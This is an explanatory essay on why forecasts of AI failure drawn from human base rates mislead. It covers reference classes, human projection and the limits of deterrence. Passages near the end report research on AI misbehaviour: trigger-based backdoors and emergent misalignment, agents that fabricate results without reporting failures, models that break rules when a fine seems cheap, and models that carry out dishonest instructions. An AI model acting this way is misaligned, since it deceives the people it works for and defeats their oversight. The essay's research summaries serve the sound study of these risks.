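# Why domain experts' base rates mislead forecasts of how AI systems will fail

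## Base rates, reference classes and what experts know

People who want to know how an AI system will fail at a job often ask those who already do the job. A firm planning to use one for legal research asks lawyers what tends to go wrong, and a hospital asks its doctors. These professionals know a lot about errors in their field, but nearly all of that knowledge comes from watching other people make them. An AI system may fail at different rates and in different ways.

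Suppose a lawyer with thirty years in practice has seen colleagues miss deadlines, misread precedents and rely on overturned decisions, but has almost never seen one invent a court decision. If a client asks how often an AI system will invent one when it drafts a brief, the lawyer would naturally answer "almost never". That answer is correct for lawyers but is a guess for the AI system, because working with lawyers reveals very little about how a language model (a program that writes text by predicting what comes next) produces a citation.

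The lawyer's figure is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a group of comparable cases. That group is the reference class, here briefs that lawyers wrote. When the lawyer applies the figure to the AI system, it becomes a human prior, an expectation about an AI system's failures based on how often people fail at the same work. Human priors can be too low, as when the lawyer expects too few invented cases, or far too high, as when a proofreader expects a misspelling every few pages.

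### Why forecasters start from a base rate

The lawyer's habit is reasonable. Researchers who study prediction have mostly criticized the opposite fault, ignoring base rates. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes what a forecaster knows about the particular case (a new novel's author, style and plot) from what the forecaster knows about how similar cases turned out (how novels sell). People rely on the particulars even when these are sparse and unreliable, and Kahneman and Tversky thought this neglect of similar cases was "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction".

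The damage is clearest in plans. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather stays good. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 5 percent chance of happening, there is a 40 percent chance of at least one. A planner who considers them one at a time rarely notices the combined risk. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to ask how long such projects usually take.

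They later named the two approaches the inside view and the outside view. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman traces the distinction to a team he assembled in the 1970s to write an Israeli school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. The team's own book took eight years. Fox had already known these figures when he wrote down his own estimate, yet it was in the same range as everyone else's.

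Kahneman calls the accuracy of that second forecast a fluke, and his argument does not depend on it. He argues that the base rate of a properly chosen reference class gives a roughly correct forecast, which the forecaster then adjusts for the particular case, optionally by formula. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, likewise traced over-optimistic forecasts to people who anchor on plans and scenarios and neglect the statistics of the past.

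Forecasting tournaments give better evidence than an anecdote. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tested a training module over four years of geopolitical tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The training took less than an hour and improved forecasters' Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, by 6 to 11 percent over a control group. The first item on its checklist was to construct comparison classes and estimate base rates, but there were nine others, so nobody can credit the whole gain to that one.

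The advice is good, and the lawyer followed it. The lawyer set aside the particulars, asked how often this sort of thing happens and consulted a large sample, but it was the wrong sample.

### One case, many classes

Any case belongs to many classes at once, and an outcome may be common in one and rare in another. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates it with a rodeo where 99 percent of the crowd did not pay to enter. Only 10 percent of the former boy scouts in the crowd did not pay, and 33 percent of the Canadians did not. Alfred is both a former boy scout and a Canadian, but he is the only one there, so his chance of not having paid can't be estimated from others like him. All three percentages are accurate, and no further counting will settle which of them applies to him.

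The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable data. That does not help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with the scouts and the Canadians. Narrowing a class also leaves fewer cases to learn from, and a class of cases identical to the one at hand is empty. Kahneman and Tversky met the same trade-off in forecasting a book's sales. The class of all hardcover novels has plenty of data but mixes very different books, while the author's own earlier books are more comparable but may be too few to show the range of possible sales.

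Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that treating every probability as conditional removes part of the puzzle. On that view, the chance that Alfred paid is always a chance given some fact about him, such as that he is a scout or that he is Canadian. Hájek concedes that the practical difficulty remains, because anyone who has to act still needs to know which condition to use.

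Like Alfred, a brief drafted by an AI system belongs to several reference classes. One could compare it with briefs by qualified lawyers, with a trainee's first draft, or with the results of a search in a legal database, which returns documents that somebody has stored there. All of these comparisons suggest that invented cases will be extremely rare. But the brief is also text from a language model, and that class gives no reason to expect invented cases to be so rare. A lawyer encountering such a system for the first time knew briefs, trainees and databases well but had no experience of language models, and so might not have noticed that there was a choice of reference class.

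Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about situations in which people make many predictions at once. Suppose two forecasters have both fitted the evidence so far, but for the same large batch of AI-drafted citations, one expects 1 in 1,000 to be false and the other expects 1 in 10. The batch is itself a reference class, and anyone can sample it. In a sample of 300, the first forecaster expects zero or one false citation, and the second expects about 30. Counting the false citations will refute at least one forecast, and whoever was wrong can revise theirs. No such test works for a single brief or for a system that nobody has used yet, the cases in which people are most inclined to ask an expert instead.

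The phrase "outside view" can hide the choice of reference class. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI forecasting, complained of this in 2021 in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*. He had heard people use the phrase for extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, averaging several methods, distrusting a claim because it sounds weird, and shifting an estimate by some intuitive amount to offset a suspected bias. His rough impression was that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. He argued that the research supports forecasts from reference classes, and that the other practices get credit for it because they share the name. He asked people to drop the phrase and say which method they were using.

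Others defended the broad usage. They replied that the methods on Kokotajlo's list all look for patterns across cases and set aside the mechanism of the single case, and that people who trust their own causal reasoning too much still need reminding to do this. The dispute is partly about word choice, but for AI failures Kokotajlo's request is more useful than the broad usage. "On the outside view, invented citations are rare" sounds like a statistic, but asking for the class and the count may reveal many lawyers and no AI systems. Kokotajlo adds, crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky, that people sometimes say "reference class" when they have only an analogy, with weaker similarities and fewer cases. An AI system differs from every lawyer in the sample far more than the lawyers differ from one another, so the comparison is an analogy no matter how many lawyers it includes.

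### When experience is a good guide

Experts may answer that long practice gives them a feel for these things that no table of frequencies can replace, and sometimes they are right. Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when in their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They came from opposing camps. Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick decisions were usually good. They agreed that intuition is reliable only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had long practice in it with rapid, clear feedback.

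Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Stock traders do not meet them, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

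Skill of this kind depends more on the task than on the person. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) listed the nature of the task as one of five factors that determine an expert's competence, and complained that earlier research had paid it too little attention. His review found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this mix fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals. For example, an auditor who is excellent with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Experts also can't easily tell where their skill stops, because sound and unsound intuitions come to mind in the same way and with much the same confidence.

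Specialists can still be useful forecasters. Kahneman and Klein report that Tetlock's earlier work found experts no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. But *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, though not at everything.

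A lawyer's feedback comes from practising law, which is a different task from estimating how often an AI system fails. The lawyer's sense of how often colleagues go wrong may be sound. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people perceive relative frequencies fairly accurately, and that weather forecasters, who repeatedly see the same patterns and learn what followed, give temperature ranges that hold about as often as they should. But the lawyer has learned only from work written by people. A senior lawyer learns that a careless-looking brief often has bad citations and a polished one seldom does, because a person who is diligent about one tends to be diligent about the other. A language model can cite a nonexistent case in polished prose. Professionals who check AI output every day are now getting relevant feedback, provided that they check whether the output was true and that the vendor does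 not replace the system before they have learned how it tends to fail.

Kahneman and Tversky also described how experts attach unstated conditions to their estimates. Someone who forecasts a firm's revenue usually assumes normal operations, with no war, depression or sabotage, and will say the estimate no longer applies if those assumptions fail. This is one reason people's ranges are too narrow. When people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure of, the true value typically fell outside them more than 25 percent of the time, instead of the expected 2 percent. Until recently, no lawyer would have thought to state the condition that a brief was written by a person who could lose their licence, because it was so ordinary.

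### How anyone can tell what an expert expected

The claim that human base rates misled an expert is a claim about what that expert believed, and the evidence for such claims is much stronger in some cases than in others.

The best evidence is a forecast that somebody recorded in advance, with a date and preferably a number, so that it can be scored. Even then, it may not show where the number came from. An expert who expected few errors might have been thinking of how often colleagues make them, or might have believed the vendor's marketing, so a forecast with written reasons is much more useful than a number alone.

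What experts say after a failure is weaker evidence of what they expected beforehand. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case about a brief that cited invented decisions, a lawyer said it had never seemed possible that the system could invent cases. Such a statement can be sincere, but people remember their earlier expectations badly once they know the outcome, and someone who faces a penalty has a reason to describe the failure as unimaginable.

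We can also infer what designers expected from the checks they built. If a pharmacy's software looks for overdoses and dangerous combinations but would let through an order for a drug that does not exist, its designers probably never expected anyone to prescribe one. Memory and self-interest cannot distort this evidence, because anyone can inspect the check. But it is only indirect evidence of what the designers believed. They may have thought of the error and judged it too expensive to catch, or they may have finished their work long before anyone proposed connecting an AI system to it. In the latter case they had no view about AI, and any mistake was made by whoever kept the old check and assumed it would be enough.

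An expert can also correctly predict how often an AI system will err without predicting which errors it will make. Suppose a trainee and an AI system each get 5 citations in 100 wrong, the trainee by giving the wrong page and the system by making up the case. An expert who predicted a 5 percent error rate would be exactly right but would still leave the firm unprepared, because a wrong page number wastes a few minutes, while an invented case can bring a court sanction.

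Predicting whether a system will break rules is a separate problem from predicting its honest mistakes. A programmer who says that an AI system will not rewrite a test to pass it is drawing on years of working with colleagues who seldom did so. Those colleagues could have lost their jobs, and most would have been ashamed. How far the system will show the same restraint depends on whether anything comparable holds it back, and even a careful count of honest mistakes gives no information about that.

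## Finding the human assumptions in an estimate of AI performance

Experts seldom say that they based a forecast about an AI system on what they know about people, and often they have not noticed that they did. Suppose a partner in a law firm predicts that a system will be reliable on simple leases and unreliable on complicated mergers. The prediction does not mention lawyers, but the partner has ranked the work by how hard lawyers find it and assumed that the system's failures will follow the same ranking. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI system. They built a simple mathematical model of this reasoning and ran experiments to test whether people reason that way.

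### How one mistake becomes evidence of low ability

The "ability model" describes how people judge each other's work. Each worker has an ability, θ, which the observer does not know, and each task has a difficulty, δ, which the observer does know. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and that succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one. Designers of standardized tests make similar assumptions when they estimate students' proficiency.

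Suppose, for example, that a new trainee is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that strong trainees fail a certain easy task 1 percent of the time and weak ones 20 percent. If the trainee fails it, the chance that the trainee is weak rises from 50 to about 95 percent. If strong trainees fail a hard task 60 percent of the time and weak ones 90 percent, a failure there raises the chance only to 60 percent. After either failure, the observer expects less of the trainee on every other task, because in this model a single quantity, ability, affects them all.

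For trainees this is sound reasoning. The trouble starts when the observer is judging an AI system and uses human difficulty in place of the system's own. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that the observer perceives as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for AI)

Here λ is the degree of projection, ranging from 0, where the observer sees correctly what is hard for the system, to 1, where the observer goes entirely by what is hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming an observer who has only a vague idea of what is hard for the system and fills the gap with what is hard for people. On that account, projection is a reasonable default for someone with little information, but it misleads whenever what is hard for people differs from what is hard for the system.

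Suppose an AI system's chance of failing a task is unrelated to how hard people find the task. A good system fails 10 percent of tasks and a poor one fails 30 percent. If the system was equally likely to be good or poor, any single failure raises the chance that it is poor to 75 percent. An observer using the trainee's numbers would raise that chance too much after a failure on an easy task, to 95 percent, and too little after a failure on a hard one, to 60 percent.

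### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave adults online 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from TIMSS, an international school test. They measured each problem's human difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. They also gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82 percent right, against 67 percent for people, and its results had no correlation with human difficulty. It failed about a fifth of the problems, both among those that almost everybody could solve and among those that hardly anybody could.

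Other participants were then paid for accurate predictions, 911 of them about how ChatGPT would do and 222 about how a randomly chosen person would do. For every 10 percentage points that a problem's human difficulty rose, the expected success rate fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Accurate predictions for ChatGPT would not have fallen at all. Participants gave it about a 90 percent chance of success on the easiest problems and 65 percent on the hardest, so they expected too few failures on problems people find easy and too many on problems people find hard.

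Their average forecast was 80 percent, which was almost exactly right. But a reviewer who used these forecasts to decide which answers to check would have concentrated on the hard problems and missed many errors on the easy ones.

The slope for ChatGPT may have been half as steep because many participants pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux found this at least as plausible as the explanation that participants only half projected. Among the tenth of the human-prediction group who were most optimistic about people, the slope was −0.35, close to the one for ChatGPT. A professional who says "treat it like a strong trainee" is also assuming that the AI resembles a skilled person.

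Participants also learned from single results much as the ability model predicts. Some of them saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and then revised their forecast for a different one. A success raised their expectations more when the first problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more when it was easy. Difficulty had about half as much influence after failures as after successes.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and Dreyfuss and Raux warn against reading its scores as a description of the best systems. Their finding concerns people's beliefs, which do not automatically become more accurate when a vendor releases a better system. People may project less now than they did in late 2023, after three more years of using these systems. The participants were members of the public, and professionals might do better, or they might do worse because they have a more detailed ranking of difficulty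 to project. Training alone does not seem to be enough. Dreyfuss and Raux cite radiologists who gave the wrong weight to good AI predictions, and highly trained consultants whose productivity fell when they misjudged whether a task was within GPT-4's competence.

### From beliefs to decisions

Someone who projects fully and sees an AI system beat people at one kind of task will conclude that it has more ability than people, and so must beat them at other kinds too. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that such a person ends up using the system for everything or for nothing, even when it would be best to use it for only part of the work.

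One experiment used two sets of problems. People solved 78 percent of the easy set and 23 percent of the hard set, while the AI system solved 66 percent of both. The best policy was to give people the easy problems and the system the hard ones. Over ten problems of each kind, that policy would average about 14.4 correct answers, against 13.2 for the system alone and 10.1 for people alone. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or the system, saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded, and then chose a final policy.

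For 59 of the participants, the system was called "Morgan" and had a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. The other 58 used a "black box", which the instructions described without any human references. At the end, 34 percent of the Morgan group handed everything to the system, compared with 15 percent of the black box group. In the Morgan group, 55 percent chose the best split, compared with 73 percent in the black box group.

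The fall in full adoption is the better supported result, because the black box also made full adoption less common in an earlier run with about 150 people in each group. That run did not show an increase in the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" in the later run.

People can project human ideas of similarity onto AI, as well as human ideas of difficulty. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org, answers parents' questions by matching them to a library of answers that staff have checked. When it makes a mistake, it usually gives good advice on a different question. In one of Dreyfuss and Raux's examples, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat and an answer about brands of baby food are both useless,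 but a person would be more likely to give the first by mistake.

Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents five real conversations with a chatbot, three useful and two failures. Half the parents saw failures that a reasonable person might have made. The other half saw stranger failures that other parents had judged equally useless. The strange failures reduced participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80 percent more than the other failures did, and their trust by 75 percent more. Afterwards, 39 percent of those who had seen strange failures chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of those who had seen strange failures used the chatbot, compared with 3.3 percent of the other group. These were only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is better evidence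 than the later use.

Dewey was right most of the time. A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would probably be confused about much else. But when software that matches texts by a similarity score makes that mistake, we may learn as little about its next answer as we would from a more understandable mistake.

### Where projection weakens

People generalize from only some of what they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and reasoning puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an AI system was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left it unchanged. Their revisions were regular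 enough for a small language model to predict from the wording of the questions. Dreyfuss and Raux think their ability model explains this pattern. In their model, people see mathematics and physics as drawing on related abilities, so they carry a result from one to the other, but not from mathematics to literature.

These beliefs affect the failure rate because people use them to decide what work to give a system. Vafa and colleagues imagine two systems that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a gap that would be bizarre in a student. A user who recognizes the first system's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. A user who sees the second do well may assume that it can do all mathematics. If that user gives it equal numbers of questions from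 all three subjects, it will get a third of them wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first system on every question.

Vafa and colleagues then used their model of how people generalize to estimate how real systems would do on the questions people chose for them. Larger systems did better when mistakes had minor consequences, but the most capable systems, such as GPT-4, could do worse when the consequences were serious, because a short interaction left people overconfident about them. These estimates were calculated from predicted beliefs rather than records of actual use, and the systems are now old. But they point to a factor that many forecasts leave out. A benchmark score measures how often a system fails on a fixed set of questions, but how many chances it gets to fail, and in what situations, depends on what its users believe it can do.

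If people reason as the ability model suggests, silly mistakes should put them off an AI system more than understandable ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) registered this prediction in advance, tested it on 577 US adults and found no significant difference. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on more diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But bids were only about a cent lower after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

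Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so a smaller effect may still exist. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, participants did react worse to errors on easy tasks. Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether a tool's errors follow the pattern people expected and how clearly people can see that pattern. In the diagram task, both error patterns were about equally easy to notice. Calculators have very different abilities from people, since they excel at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people know what calculators can do and rely on them without worry. On this view, people can get used to a system with unusual strengths and weaknesses if these are easy to learn, which is harder when the failures are spread over thousands of legal or medical questions.

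The third study of this kind, *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), found that people treat AI partly as a person and partly as a machine. Its 900 participants saw the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. Depending on their group, they believed the sequences came from an AI system predicting share prices, a human forecaster doing the same, or rolls of dice. They then said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. They were more willing to do so when the record contained more successes, and this effect was strongest for the human forecaster, weaker for AI and weakest for dice. After a streak, the dice group tended to expect a reversal, while the AI and human groups reacted in much the same way as each other.

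An estimate can combine assumptions about people with assumptions about machines. A lawyer might trust a system's citations because lawyers do not invent cases, and its sums because computers do not miscalculate. Neither belief comes from the system's own results, so comparing the system to a calculator or a database instead of a person does not help much.

### Whether AI errors cluster

Human assumptions also affect where people look for errors. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes what people have learned to expect of one another. People make errors at the edge of their knowledge, so one mistake in calculus suggests more. They make more errors when they are tired or distracted, and they tend to say that they don't know when they are out of their depth. Many safeguards rely on such patterns. Casinos, for instance, rotate their dealers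 because people who do the same task for too long start making mistakes.

According to Schneier and Sanders, language models don't follow these patterns. The models' errors seem to be spread randomly across topics, and a completely wrong answer is worded as confidently as a right one. If so, a reviewer cannot find bad answers by looking for hesitation or concentrating on difficult subjects.

The warning about confidence is easier to act on, since it takes little effort to stop treating a fluent tone as a sign of accuracy. The claim about clustering is less secure. Schneier and Sanders offer no counts to support it. ChatGPT's steady failure rate in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment fits the claim, but that experiment sorted problems by difficulty, not by topic, and used one old system. Schneier and Sanders also mention errors that do cluster. Some language models recall the beginning and end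 of a long document better than the middle, and some guess familiar place names when the right answer is an exotic one. Anthis and colleagues add that AI systems have failed at counting letters in common words and at familiar riddles with altered wording. These failures cluster around features of the input that nobody would use to predict a person's mistakes.

Researchers have also produced extreme clustering of failures on purpose. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes an experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's text. The models behaved normally unless the trigger was present, in which case they also behaved badly in many other ways. An evaluator who sampled ordinary requests would have estimated a failure rate near zero and had no warning about requests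 that contained the trigger.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misaligned behaviour can differ markedly in which behaviours are affected, and that a low overall rate can conceal a large change in one of them. This evidence concerns harmful behaviour after special training, so it does not settle whether a current system's ordinary mistakes cluster by subject. Anyone who needs to know must sort that system's errors and count them. Still, assuming that AI errors are random is no safer than assuming that they resemble human errors.

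### Whether AI specialists predict better

AI safety researchers, unlike lawyers and doctors, study AI failures for a living. Evans and colleagues tested some of these researchers. The team had trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with an undisclosed security hole. The training data contained no other bad behaviour. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes gave malicious advice, praised Nazis and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour after narrow training.

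Before publishing, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. The researchers did not know which results were real. Overall, they found the real ones highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans's description of the survey appears in *on emergent misalignment*, a commentary that collected reactions to the study. Evans later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it was "a little survey" and that, as far as Evans knew, no theory had predicted the effect.

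The survey's design deals well with hindsight. Once the study was out, many people online called the result obvious, and the commentary argues that most of them were misremembering what they had believed. The survey also hid the real results among plausible alternatives, which kept respondents from guessing what the team wanted to hear. But it asked them to rate their surprise rather than give probabilities, and these ratings don't show what respondents had expected instead. One commenter who admitted being surprised would have expected the model to become less capable in general and to volunteer hacking when asked about code.

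A comparison with people might have helped here. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a trusting customer's program is probably dishonest in other ways. Evans tentatively offers a similar explanation. A language model learns from text written by people, in which characters who are malicious in general are far more common than characters who are malicious only when writing Python, so training on the insecure code may push the model towards the more common type. The specialists did not foresee this even though they knew how such models work, and their mistake may not have come from assuming the model would behave like a person.

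Even experimental results can be difficult to interpret. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments in which a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. Most of the apparent recovery came from differences in the length of the training responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. They concluded that emergent misalignment is real but much more brittle than earlier work had implied. A specialist who now predicts it after every kind of narrow training would be overcorrecting.

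### Questions that expose a human assumption

Anyone who has to judge an estimate can put these questions to the person who made it.

- Whose failures does the number come from? If the answer is colleagues, trainees or "experience", it is a human prior.
- Does the estimate put most of the failures on the tasks that people find hardest? If so, ask for results from the system that follow that order.
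- Has one absurd mistake or one brilliant answer changed the forecast for unrelated tasks?
- Would the estimate be the same if the system had no name, no chat window and no conversational manner?
- Will the people checking the output look for hesitation, or for several errors together? They may need another way to choose what to check.
- After a few early successes, what else will users give the system to do, and has anyone tested it on that work?
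- Is the expert relying on good behaviour in one kind of task as evidence of good behaviour in another?

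## Checking whether the costs that restrain people restrain the system

A base rate for human misconduct describes how people behave under restraint. Lawyers seldom invent court decisions, for example, but that record does not show what they would do if nothing stopped them. Before applying such a base rate to an AI system, a forecaster has to check whether each restraint also applies to the system.

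### What holds a person back

In the deterrence theory that the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, people obey a rule when the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the benefit. Adding two other costs gives a simple model of misconduct at work. A person cheats when

gain > (chance of detection × penalty) + moral cost + effort

Moral cost is the discomfort or loss of self-respect that makes a person refuse a profitable dishonest act. Effort is the work that cheating takes.

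Suppose a junior lawyer has a brief due in the morning and can't find a decision to support one of its arguments. Inventing one would save a night of research, which the lawyer values at $1,000. The other side will probably look the case up, so the chance of detection is 50 percent, and a ruined career would cost $500,000. The lawyer would also pay $5,000 to avoid feeling like a fraud. Making up a convincing name, court, date and quotation would take an hour of work, worth $100. The expected cost is therefore $255,100, far more than the $1,000 benefit, so the lawyer doesn't invent the decision.

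If nobody checked citations, the expected penalty would fall to zero, but the remaining $5,100 in costs would still far exceed the gain. If the moral cost were also gone, the same lawyer would gain $1,000 for $100 of effort, and would cheat. Someone who had watched lawyers only in the first two situations would have seen no invented cases and would have no warning that they would appear in the third.

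### Penalties and effort for an AI system

An AI system has no licence or salary to lose. The firm that uses it can lose clients, and the vendor can lose the firm's business, but neither loss affects the system while it writes. A penalty can change its behaviour only through training, if the developer gave similar outputs low scores, or through the text it receives.

What a system's instructions say about enforcement can greatly affect whether it follows a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as the purchasing assistant of a simulated company. An environmental rule required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the rule was a plain command with no mention of enforcement, Google's Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified supplier.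 When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it chose one only 34 percent of the time. When they described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it always chose one again.

The simple model does not predict this, because Gemini would not have paid the fine and adding a small penalty to a rule should never reduce compliance. People sometimes react the same way, though. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. With the small fine, five of the twelve models still followed the command every time. Across all the wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for one model to 89.5 percent for another, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply.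 "AI systems" is therefore too broad a reference class for forecasting rule-breaking.

In 96 percent of violations, the model's explanation of its choice mentioned the regulation. An employee who broke the rule would be more likely to keep quiet, so an auditor who looks only for signs of concealment could miss violations described openly in the output.

Effort restrains a language model even less than penalties do. It produces real and invented citations in the same way, by predicting text, and the two are about equally long. Inventing a case can even take less work than finding a real one, which may require a search that fails. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models as agents, which carry out tasks step by step with tools. When something blocked the work, the agents often guessed results, substituted other sources or fabricated files without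 reporting the failure. Instructions designed to prevent this helped only a little.

Deliberate lying may take a model extra work. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models produced more reasoning text when told to lie, possibly because lying went against their training to be honest. But longer reasoning doesn't deter a model from lying unless something penalizes length, and a model that invents a plausible citation to fill a gap usually hasn't been told to lie.

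### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of people and AI systems on moral cost. It used a standard test of honesty in which a participant sees ten die rolls, reports them and earns one cent per point. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

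In the main version, 390 people each wrote two instructions for reporting the rolls on their behalf, one for a person and one for a machine. They later stated which numbers they had wanted reported, and the researchers used these numbers to classify each instruction as a request for honesty, partial cheating or full cheating. Another 975 people and GPT-4 then carried out the instructions without knowing whether the writer had meant them for a person or a machine. The 975 people could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money.

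People carried out 42 percent of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4 carried out 93 percent. Both carried out over 96 percent of the honest requests, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

The second task was closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then wrote instructions about how much of it to declare. A 35 percent tax on declared income went to the Red Cross. This time 869 people acted as agents. They followed 90 percent of honest requests and GPT-4 followed 94 percent, so the summary's "over 96 percent" fits only the die rolls. The working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues gives a full breakdown of what happened when the writer wanted to declare nothing:

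| Income declared | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 35% | 35% |
| Some of it | 39% | 4% |
| None of it | 26% | 61% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the gap to moral cost, which people bear and machines do not. The tax figures fit this explanation only in part. GPT-4 declared everything as often as people did, so something was leading it to report honestly in those cases. But people often told a smaller lie, and GPT-4 almost never did. Someone who expected an AI system to lie every time would have been wrong about a third of the time, and someone who expected it to compromise as people do would also have been wrong.

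Newer models at the time did no better. In the die-roll task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 percent of full-cheating requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 percent. Compliance was lower in the tax task but was still the most common response from every model.

The researchers then tested three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting "under any circumstances". They put each warning either in the system prompt, where a company sets standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message. On the die rolls, all six combinations made GPT-4 mostly honest. The other three models still cheated in most cases unless the ban came at the end of the user's message. In the tax task, all three warnings made most models mainly honest when placed at the end of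 the user's message, though Llama was an exception.

The most effective warning is the least practical, because a user who wants to cheat will not add it. A company could add it automatically, but would have to anticipate and prohibit each kind of cheating separately, including kinds that a new employee doesn't need a rule against, such as misreporting dice.

People are also more likely to cheat when they delegate to a machine, especially if they don't have to spell out what they want. In two earlier experiments, about 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls. This fell to about 75 percent when they wrote explicit rules for a machine, and to about half when they chose the data to train it on. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose full accuracy.

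An estimate of total misconduct has to include changes in both how often people ask for cheating and how often those requests are carried out. Suppose 5 in 100 instructions to human assistants ask for full cheating and the assistants carry out 42 percent of those requests, producing about 2 dishonest reports. If a vaguer interface raises the requests to 30 in 100 and the system carries out 93 percent of them, there will be about 28 dishonest reports.

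### Where rates stand now

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the die-roll and tax tasks on current models, so the 93 and 61 percent figures should not be used as today's rates. Tests of newer models for other kinds of dishonesty have produced widely varying results.

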